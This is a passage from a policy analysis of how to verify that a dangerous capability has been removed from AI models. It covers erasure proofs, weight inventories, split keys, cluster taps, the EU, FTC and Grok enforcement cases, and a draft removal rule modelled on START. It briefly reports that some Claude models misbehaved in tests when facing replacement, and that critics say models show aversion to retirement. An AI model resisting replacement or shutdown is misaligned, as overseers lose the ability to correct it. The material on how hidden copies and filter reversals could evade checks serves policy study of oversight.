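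Both papers avoid the problem by storing information in quantum states, which in general nobody can copy. Researchers are still developing the idea, for example in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026). The method doesn't help with AI models, because the chips that run them need the weights as ordinary numbers.

Copying a model is also fast. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which would cross a 400-gigabit data-center link in 40 seconds. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the copy would cost about $480 a year.

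A counterpart can at least check that a particular machine has been erased. In a proof of secure erasure, the owner fills the machine's memory with numbers that take time to compute. The counterpart then asks for the contents of random locations and sets a deadline too short for the owner to recompute them. Correct answers by the deadline show that the numbers filled the memory, leaving no room for anything else.

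samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, estimates from early experiments that wiping the working memory of one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Including its disks could take more than 24 hours. The owner has to wipe everything at once, or it could move a file from one disk to another ahead of the wipe. Up to a gigabyte of basic software would probably have to stay. That is far too little space for a large model, but one of the removable knowledge modules described earlier, at about 100 megabytes, would fit.

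### Controlling the copies that remain

A counterpart can still make a hidden copy riskier to keep and harder to use. Cankaya proposes that developers give an independent body the hash of every checkpoint, meaning every version of a model they save during or after training. If inspectors later found a file missing from this inventory, they could prove a violation without testing what the file could do.

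An inventory covers only what the developer declares, and nuclear inspections have had the same weakness. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts how an inspection system built around declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and how Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it. Governments then strengthened the system, and its strongest version has had no known major failure. But satellites can help inspectors find secret nuclear sites, and they can't find a disk that holds a copy of a model.

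Another option is for the developer to keep the old weights but encrypt them and split the key with the counterpart, so that using the model would require both halves. Scher and Thiergart also discuss encrypting weights so that only certain chips can unlock them, though they doubt that current chips are secure enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could show that a model's weights had been sent only to a named set of machines.

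None of these arrangements can detect a copy that the developer made before they began. They would work best if they started during training, before anyone knew that the model would have to lose a capability.

A site can also make it hard to take the weights out. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that flows into and out of a group of chips, to stop distant sites from training a model together. The same limit would slow the export of weights. At one megabyte per second, sending 2 terabytes would take 23 days. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put a tap on every data cable into a site and hash everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Guards would still have to stop people from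 carrying the weights out on a disk.

Governments could also monitor large computing sites more broadly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this, including security features in chips, network taps, power sensors and interviews with staff. It covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Such monitoring might catch a developer offering the old model to millions of people, but a stored file needs no AI chips, and restoring a capability might take only days. Baker and colleagues add that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure.

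### Staff reports and penalties

People may be the best source of evidence about a hidden copy. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 19 percent with two people and 88 percent with twenty. One engineer can copy a file, but putting the old model back into a product would probably involve many people, so whistleblowers are more likely to expose use of the old weights than their storage.

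Penalties can partly make up for a low chance of detection. Cankaya applies a rule from cryptography that cheating is unprofitable if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If a hidden model is worth $1 billion to a developer, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion at a 5 percent chance of detection, or $2 billion at a 50 percent chance.

But a large penalty needs clear evidence. A mismatched hash could come from a software fault, and Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

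### Why developers keep old models

Developers also keep old weights for legitimate reasons. They may need to go back to a previous version if an update goes wrong, and some of the tests described earlier compare an edited model with the original.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to let researchers study past models and to keep open the possibility of offering them again to users who value them. It also cites safety, because some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

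A retired model can stay in service. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to software developers. Anthropic also hopes to make other past models public again at some point, according to its documentation page *Model deprecations*.

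In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) said these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Other companies may still keep their old models without having promised to. Some critics want Anthropic to go further. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) objects to retiring models at all, on the grounds that many of them show a strong aversion to it.

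A rule that required developers to delete old weights would force Anthropic to break its promise to keep them. Sealed storage with a split key would preserve the weights, but Anthropic could no longer bring a model back on its own.

### Checking without revealing secrets

Under START, crews could cover their reentry vehicles during an inspection. AI inspections need to protect secrets on both sides. A developer wants to protect its weights, code and customers' data. The examiners want to keep their questions secret, both to keep the test fair and because good questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves.

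The general solution, as an article in Lawfare explains, is for one side to run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result and evidence that it used the right program and data. In *Attestable Audits*, the developer and the examiners each send encrypted files to the protected environment, which runs the test and produces a signed score.

Cankaya's design works without a chip that both sides would have to trust. The developer gives the counterpart only hashes of its activity and keeps the underlying records. The counterpart later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must bring the matching records into a sealed room with no network connection. Computers there repeat the work, and only an answer in a format agreed beforehand leaves the room.

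The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier would make the sealed room unnecessary if they were fast enough. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove one token from a 7-billion-weight model. With another system, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparatory computation.

| Tool | Readiness for the largest models |
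|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Ready, if someone other than the developer can make sure it comes from the right file |
| Attestation by protected chips | Available for models spread over several GPUs, but not proven against an owner who tampers with the hardware |
| Re-running sampled answers | Tested on models with up to 30 billion weights; needs a secure place to hold a closed model's weights |
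| Network taps and sealed rooms | Designs, not yet working systems |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Far too slow |

Inspectors could start sooner by watching on site as the developer's staff load the weights and run the tests. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often substitute for missing technology, but it exposes more secrets, and inspectors may find it hard to be sure which code is running.

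### When the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and no one can enforce their withdrawal. The developer can take down its own page and ask other sites to remove their copies, but it can't delete copies on private disks and may not know who has them. A website could use hashes to block exact copies, but changing a single weight would evade the block.

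A model is easier to withdraw if it stays on its developer's servers than if its weights are published. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, wrote that the US government pulled Fable 5 in June. Customers were using it again in July, so Anthropic had evidently kept the weights. If the company had published them, the government could have stopped Anthropic from offering the model but could not have stopped others from running it.

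Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to identify. Anyone with the weights can use *API-TAIL* or re-run answers at temperature zero, but outsiders can't do either with a closed model unless its developer gives them access. A counterpart can therefore often confirm that a company is running a published model, but can't make everyone stop running it.

A developer could still truthfully declare that its next version lacks a capability or that its own service no longer offers it, but not that it had removed the capability from the version it had already published. Some people would prevent this problem by banning publication. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed a general ban. Without a general ban, a government that wants to be able to withdraw a particular model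 has to examine it before the developer releases the weights.

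## What do current laws and commitments require when a capability must be withdrawn?

EU regulators can make a developer take an AI model off the EU market, and in March 2026 a court in Amsterdam banned xAI's chatbot Grok from producing certain sexualized images. Neither the EU power nor the ban requires the developer to change the model's weights or to make the capability hard to restore. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and made companies delete whole models, but it did so because of the data used to build them rather than their capabilities.

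| Measure | What must go | Who declares it | Who checks | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A serious risk, or the model's place on the market | No declaration required; the developer may offer commitments | The EU's AI Office | Not mentioned |
| FTC order against Everalbum, 2021 | Models built with improperly used photos | The company, in a sworn statement | The FTC | A new model is allowed if users consent |
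| Amsterdam court order, 2026 | Grok's production of two kinds of image | xAI and X, in writing | No appointed inspector | Would break the ban |
| Canadian recommendations, 2026 | Grok's image tool, until its safeguards are shown to work | xAI and X, in regular reports | An outside auditor, once a year | Not mentioned |

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The official text of *Article 93*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the European Commission to ask a model's developer to meet its basic legal duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

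The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling it means getting it back from the organizations that use it or disabling it. A developer could do either and still keep the model's weights. Article 93 doesn't specify what should happen to the weights or when the model may return to the market.

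A request to reduce a risk is closer to a declared removal. Suppose evaluators find that a model can break into company networks. The developer could offer to add a filter or retrain the model, and the Commission could make that offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer could also promise never to restore the capability, but the article doesn't require this, so the Commission could close the case after accepting a filter that the developer can switch off.

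The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through its programming interface "or other technical means, including source code". A developer that refuses faces a fine. What the experts could learn depends on whether those other means include fine-tuning the model.

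A withdrawn model that stays in use inside the company may still be subject to the Act. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume that models they never release are exempt from the law. If that is right, the Commission would keep some authority over a retained copy, provided it knew the copy existed.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Just before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small team for examinations that can require thousands of attempts at a single task.

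The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, writes that the Office has also opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers.

In September, a journalist asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond to incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against any model so far.

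### Deleting a model because of its data

In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. The order gave the company 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with photos from users who had not agreed to that use. Everalbum also had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

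This resembles a declared removal because the order named what had to be removed, set a deadline and exposed anyone who lied about complying to prosecution. It could not rule out that another copy existed, but an executive risks more by lying under oath than by issuing a vague press release.

The order was about the source of the data, however, so Everalbum could build another face recognition model with photos from users who consented. Such an order makes sense for a privacy violation, but it would be little help against a model that had learned to attack computer networks from lawfully obtained text, because there would be no improperly used data to base the deletion on.

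### What xAI said it had disabled

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it on the social network X by tagging @Grok in a public thread, or through a separate app and website. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any image on the network with Grok, including other people's photos.

Users were soon asking Grok to undress real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The companies began investigating on December 28. They later described their response to a Dutch court and to Canada's privacy regulator:

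| Date in 2026 | What the companies said they did |
|---|---|
| January 4 | Strengthened the filters against sexualized images of children |
| January 8 | Stopped the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualized images of identifiable people, and limited its image tools to paying subscribers |
| January 14 | Applied the same block to Grok's other versions |
| By January 20 | Had limits in place worldwide on images of real people in revealing clothing |

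As the companies described them, these measures were filters, refusals and limits on access, which leave a model's underlying ability in place.

Critics immediately doubted the first restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that regulators, experts and victims did not consider a paywall a solution, although it might help identify people who misused the tool.

The public announcement on January 14 was also narrower than it may have sounded. X said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*), wording that covers the account on X but not the app or the website. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called the measures "a welcome development" and continued the investigation it had opened three days earlier (Ofcom, 2026).

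### What outsiders found when they tried it

Journalists were the first to test the claim. Two days after the announcement, The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photos of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the results on X. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters gave Grok a series of requests and sometimes still got sexualized images, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

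On January 20, three Brazilian agencies jointly recommended that Grok's operators prevent these images. Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, wanted tougher action, according to Tech Policy Press. On February 11, the agencies decided that X's reported measures were insufficient. Their own preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing sexualized images of children and of adults who had not consented, and X had supplied no technical documents or other evidence that its measures worked. Two of the agencies then ordered X to fix the problem immediately, according to Digital Policy Alert.

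In the Netherlands, the tests led to a court ruling. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, had demanded on February 4 that the companies stop. On March 6, after Offlimits sued, the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed intimate images of real people without consent or sexual images of children.

The two sides met on March 9. Offlimits told the lawyers that its tests still produced such images, and the lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact wording of the requests, the dates and the results. After the meeting that day, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. It sent the companies examples on March 11, the day before the hearing.

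The lawyers' request was reasonable, because a company needs such details to fix a fault. But a company that knows the exact wording of the test questions can also block only those questions, so a counterpart that shares its questions should keep others in reserve.

The companies told the Amsterdam District Court that they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that the version of Grok inside X had refused them. The court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) found that this was not enough to remove the doubt. The court did not explain why, but there are good reasons. Grok's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the companies could have changed the filters since March 9, and a refusal in one version doesn't show what the others will do.

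The judge also found contradictions in the companies' case:

- They claimed that Grok could not produce sexual images of children, but also argued that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance.
- Their list of protected services left out the separate app, for no clear reason. (They later told the Canadian regulator that the January 14 block covered every version.)
- They had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because the law prohibits such tests.

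Legal limits on testing would be a problem for any rule about illegal material. A developer can't responsibly declare a capability gone if nobody may lawfully test for it, so a government that wants the declaration may also have to authorize someone to run the tests.

### The Amsterdam order

On March 26 the court banned xAI from producing or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or offering child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its network while Grok breaks the ban. The companies also had to confirm in writing that they had complied and explain how.

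The companies had argued that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The court answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the harm, whether or not it is also liable for the images. In *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, Golunova (2026) stresses that the companies had not shown that their measures were effective. Offlimits had to raise a reasonable doubt, and the companies could not dispel it. Raising such a doubt is much easier for a counterpart than proving that a capability remains.

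The court named no inspector, but the penalties give Offlimits a reason to keep checking. Each of the three companies must pay the foundation €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. A company that never complied would reach that maximum after 100 days, and Offlimits would then have to go back to court to put more financial pressure on it.

The ban has no end date, so xAI would break it by allowing the images again in six months, just as it would by failing to stop them in March. In this respect, the ban resembles START's rule against putting removed warheads back. But the court left the method to xAI and did not ask how quickly the company could reverse it. If xAI switched off a filter, Offlimits might not find out until new images appeared.

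The order's reach is less clear. Offlimits' lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Tech Policy Press that Grok and X must stop undressing Dutch people for users everywhere, not only in the Netherlands. But the order protects residents of the Netherlands, and a filter usually can't tell from a photo where someone lives, so the safest way for xAI to comply would be to block such images of any real person.

### Half of an unknown number

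Canada's investigation produced the most detailed public account of the safeguards. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published on June 11, concluded that both companies had broken the country's privacy law. The Commissioner relied on the companies' submissions and public information, and reported no tests of its own.

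X told the Commissioner in March that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the starting number. If that number was close to the nonprofit group's estimate of 3 million images in 11 days, half of it would still be more than 130,000 images a day. xAI supplied no figures on how well its measures worked in the separate app and website.

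The Commissioner also cited more encouraging findings from AI Forensics, another nonprofit. More than half of the Grok images it examined from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share was close to 10 percent. Not all of those images were abusive, and some users may have stopped requesting them because of the outcry, but the early restrictions probably reduced the problem. Later tests in Brazil and the Netherlands showed that it had not been eliminated.

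The Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool on all their products until they could show the safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, saying they were taking all reasonable steps and a suspension was not warranted. A suspension would have stopped every harmless use of the tool, and the Commissioner accepted that the companies had a legitimate business interest in offering an image tool.

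The companies agreed to an annual independent third-party audit until the problem was fully resolved, with statistics on how effective the safeguards were. They also promised quarterly reports with evidence. By June they had improved their detection of requests to remove clothing and further limited nonpaying users. The Commissioner still considered the matter unresolved, and pointed out that the companies had written about what the new safeguards "will improve" rather than what they had achieved.

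The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, could only recommend the suspension. In a news release, he argued that the case showed the need for a law with fines and the power to issue orders.

### The open cases and the new EU ban

The day after the Canadian findings, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform. Hosting old images doesn't prove that Grok can still make new ones, but those images can still harm the people they show.

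Ofcom has still not reached a decision. In October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and it had not yet issued provisional findings. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block the site. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom has less authority over Grok outside X, because British law limits what it can do about chatbots that aren't part of a social network.

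The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that chooses which products its reports cover can leave out the most important one. A declared removal would have the same weakness if it covered only some versions of a model.

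By early December none of these authorities appeared to have confirmed that Grok's safeguards worked. On the day of the Amsterdam ruling, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a ban on AI services that undress people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) reported. The ban is part of the AI Act and began to apply on December 2.

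Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the ones it had. She argues that Grok lacked safeguards because someone chose to remove them or not to build them. The ban may still help, because it applies directly to this use of AI, whereas the Amsterdam court had to rely on data protection law and a general duty of care. The ban is too new to have an enforcement record.

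### Auditors, alerts and a brake on training

Six companies also made broader voluntary promises about the most capable models when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

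One of the six is SpaceX, which has owned xAI, the maker of Grok, since February. SpaceX has therefore promised an outside audit to both the White House and Canada's Privacy Commissioner. The Canadian audit is specifically about how well the safeguards stop sexualized images. An auditor of internal controls could find that a company follows its procedures without learning whether a particular capability is gone.

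Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Without a common limit, two signers could test the same model, get the same result and disagree about whether a capability had to be removed.

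Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules to their advantage. Amodei opposes a general pause, which some critics of the industry want.

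A government power to block training could stop a dangerous capability before it exists. It could also stop a developer from restoring a removed capability, since restoration is usually a form of training, but only if the power applied to small enough training runs. In the small experiment on removing biology, restoring the subject took 5 percent or less of the original training, so a power limited to the largest runs would not cover it.

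## What would a removal rule modelled on START say?

A rule modelled on START would keep counting an AI model at the capability level it had before the removal, and would lower that level only if the developer had made the capability slow to restore. No known proposal does this. The closest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, written out article by article, that cites START among its precedents. It would limit the computation used in training rather than the capabilities of finished models, but several of its provisions would suit a removal rule.

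### A draft rule

The draft uses the capability from the earlier example, finding and exploiting flaws in 100 unfamiliar programs. It assumes that a developer is barred from offering the public any model that counts at 50 or more. All its numbers are placeholders.

1. Before a removal, examiners test the model with its safeguards off. The model counts at the highest score they obtain until the counterpart grants credit.
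2. The developer earns credit only for methods on an agreed list, and only if the counterpart watches the removal or can replay a log of it.
3. The amount of credit depends on the restoration cost, which examiners measure by trying to restore the capability.
4. A developer may hold credit for at most three models at a time.
5. Each data center runs only one declared version of a model.
6. Any model that a developer makes from a covered model's weights or outputs counts at the same baseline until examiners have tested it.
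7. The developer declares every retained copy and encrypts it, and the counterpart holds half of the key. The developer gives 60 days' notice before restoring the capability.
8. Examiners may check at short notice which weights a data center is running, and may repeat the restoration test every six months.
9. A standing commission settles disputes. Until it does, the model counts at its baseline.

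### Where the clauses come from

The baseline corresponds to START's attributed number of warheads, which for most new missiles was at least the largest load in any flight test. START also presumed that a launcher was full. According to the US commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, an emptied silo still counted as holding a missile. Scher and colleagues make a similar presumption about AI chips, under which even a broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

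Such presumptions protect the counterpart, but they can produce odd results. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department fact sheet, points out that START went on counting empty Peacekeeper silos and 96 launch tubes on converted submarines, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles. A developer that has really removed a capability needs a way to lower its count, which is the purpose of granting credit.

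START made owners replace some platforms without defining a platform or letting anyone check the work. The draft rule would avoid both faults by listing removal methods and requiring witnesses or logs. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per weight. Each entry on the list would therefore have to state the method's settings, and examiners would have to test compressed versions of the model as well.

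The parties also need a quick way to strike off a method that someone has defeated. Requiring unanimity could prevent this. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, give the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement that works by consensus. Russia has been accused of blocking updates to its control lists. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of a technical body could change some thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

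START's ceiling of 1,250 limited how many warheads a side could put back. A ceiling on models can't limit an AI breakout in the same way, because a developer that restores one model can run it on all its chips. START's cap of 50 missile storage and repair sites per side is a closer precedent. According to the American commentary, a fixed quota of inspections would have given no confidence if a side could declare any number of sites. A limit of three models would likewise keep the examiners' work manageable.

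START assigned the same number of warheads to every missile of one type at a base, so inspectors needed to know only that number. If each data center could run only one version of a model, any other version an examiner found there would be a violation. Developers would lose some flexibility. A company with an edited version for the public and an unedited one for approved customers would have to run them in different data centers, and could not shift work freely between them when one was busy.

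START used measurements such as length and throw-weight to decide whether a missile was new. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI models, so the draft uses descent instead. A fine-tuned, compressed or distilled model keeps its parent's baseline, while a model trained from scratch gets its own. START similarly counted every missile of a type as a weapon once a country had tested or deployed one of them to deliver a weapon.

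Scher and colleagues would also cap further training of older models at 10²³ operations, a tenth of their limit for new models, and start monitoring it at 10²². Restoring a removed capability could take far fewer operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore biological knowledge took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Training a model with a trillion weights on the same text would take about 1.8 × 10²¹, less than a fifth of the monitoring threshold. A treaty that limited only computation would therefore not cover training of this size.

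START generally required stored missiles to be kept at least 100 kilometers from the launchers that could fire them, to hinder quick reloading. Distance doesn't stop anyone from copying a file, so the draft relies on encryption and a split key. The draft's notice period is closer to New START's rule, which allowed a country to put warheads back if it reported the change. When a developer announces a restoration, the counterpart doesn't have to detect it and needs time only to respond. A response took 45 days in the earlier example, so 60 days' notice would leave a 15-day margin.

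Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving an AI treaty altogether. Finke reasons that a country outside the treaty might start building a large data center to catch up, and the fastest one so far took about four months to build. Restoring a capability requires no construction, so there is less reason for its notice period to be as long.

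START's ten warhead inspections a year were routine, so a country could carry one out without accusing the other of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, but doing so amounts to a public charge of cheating, and nobody had ever done it when Baker and colleagues reviewed the record in 2025.

START had two opposite ways of handling an unresolved dispute. A country that deployed a new kind of weapon and denied that the treaty covered it had to discuss the matter but could keep deploying the weapon. But neither side could convert a launcher for mobile missiles to fire a different missile until both had agreed on a procedure, which gave each side a veto. The draft follows the rule on launchers, because a developer could release a disputed model to millions of people while the commission was still discussing it.

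This default also removes a developer's incentive to boycott the commission, because the draft would leave it with the higher count. START's commission decided by consensus, as did its successor under New START. When the United States formally accused Russia of noncompliance in January 2023, the successor had not met since October 2021, according to Wasil and colleagues.

### Grades of removal

START measured one kind of reversibility in hours. It banned "rapid reload", which meant reloading a silo in less than 12 hours, or a mobile launcher in less than four, after a missile had left it. It set no minimum time for putting warheads back on a missile. The draft rule applies a similar measure of reversibility to the removal of an AI capability, with three grades.

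| Grade | What examiners find | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The model scores 50 or more once they switch off its safeguards | None |
| Suppressed | It stays below 50 with safeguards off, but reaches 50 within the restoration budget | Up to 10 points |
| Removed | It stays below 50 throughout the restoration budget | Full |

The small credit for suppression follows START's rule that most missiles needed a new platform only if they lost more than two warheads. A model with a baseline of 55 would be only slightly over the limit if someone restored the capability, so accepting a weaker method carries little risk.

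The restoration budget is the amount of training that examiners may use to bring the capability back. It should match what a developer could do in secret before the counterpart noticed and responded:

restoration budget = share of computing power the developer could hide × (days to notice + days to respond).

The share is a percentage of the cluster that trained the original model. If the counterpart monitors large data centers well enough that the developer could hide only 5 percent, the earlier figures of 30 days to notice and 45 to respond give a budget of 0.05 × 75 = 3.75 days, or 90 hours, on the whole cluster. That is about 4.2 percent of the original training run if the run took 90 days.

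Without monitoring, the developer could secretly use the whole cluster, and the budget would be 75 days, far more than any method in the small experiment on removing biology could withstand. Against a budget of 4.2 percent, representation misdirection (0.7 percent) would still fail, but data filtering and deleting separable weights (4.6 to 5 percent) would narrowly pass.

Examiners should also get the developer's help, including any text it filtered out of the training data, since a developer restoring the capability in secret would have these advantages. They should work at the developer's site and afterward destroy any model in which they restore the capability. Otherwise the test could leave behind a model with the capability the rule is meant to remove.

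### Two models with the same score

The following numbers are invented. Two developers each have a model with a baseline of 80, and each removes the skill by a method on the list. Afterward, both models solve 12 of the 100 tasks with their safeguards off. Examiners then use 90 hours of cluster time on each model to try to restore the skill.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 80 |
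| Score after removal | 12 | 12 |
| Highest score during the restoration test | 71 | 24 |
| Time to reach 50 | 4 hours | Not reached in 90 hours |
| Share of lost points recovered | 87% | 18% |
| Grade | Suppressed | Removed |
| Credit | 10 | 56 |
| Counts at | 70 | 24 |

Model B's developer may offer it to the public, but Model A's developer may not, even though the two models would look the same on an ordinary test. Restoring Model A to 50 with 5 percent of the cluster would take 80 hours, or a little over three days, while the counterpart would need 30 days just to notice.

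Model B counts at 24, the highest score anyone could get from it, even though it scored 12 after the removal. It doesn't matter here whether the extra 12 points came from old knowledge or new learning, because a developer could regain them either way.

If the original training cost $500 million, a test at 4.2 percent of that would cost about $21 million per model. The developer should pay, since it is asking for credit. A smaller developer might find it cheaper to keep the model off the market.

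### How long the credit lasts

A removal that passes today may fail later, because restoring the capability gets easier over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a related problem with a mathematical model in which two countries agree to pause AI development. One country is six months behind the other, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Two years later, it would need less than six months.

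With less time to respond, each country needs closer monitoring to deter the other from cheating. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that period to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts, but the mechanism applies to any rule that relies on having time to respond.

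The faster computing power grows, the larger the restoration budget a removal rule needs. If a developer's computing power doubled in six months and it could still hide 5 percent, examiners would need twice the computation to match the hidden share. Algorithms would also improve. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, each operation would achieve about 2.4 times as much after six months. With both changes, the hidden 5 percent could achieve almost five times as much as before.

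If undoing a removal takes 5 percent of the original training and the budget is 4.2 percent, better algorithms alone would use up the margin in about five weeks. If the counterpart could cut the hidden share from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the margin would last almost six months. More monitoring may therefore be a cheaper way to prolong the credit than a better removal method. In either case, the credit needs an expiry date, after which the model returns to its baseline unless it passes a new test.

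### The New START approach

New START's negotiators took a simpler approach and counted only mounted warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), they cared less about preventing every form of cheating than about maintaining cooperation and openness. The two sides updated their totals every six months.

An AI version would check only which models a developer was running and what those models could do. The developer could keep its old weights and restore a capability at any time, as long as it reported the change and stayed within the limit. Examiners would then not need most of the draft rule, including the list of methods, the restoration test and control over retained copies. They probably would not need the clause on descendants either. Pifer noted that New START did not define a new type of missile, because inspectors could count the warheads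 on any missile they chose.

But this approach depends on inspections that never stop. Ten visits a year were enough for missiles because refilling them takes months. A data center can switch models in minutes, so a few visits would reveal little about what it ran in between. Inspectors would need chips that continuously report which weights they have loaded, or frequent samples of the model's answers. After New START's inspections stopped, refilling missiles would still take months, but if an AI developer shut inspectors out, nothing would slow down restoring the capability.

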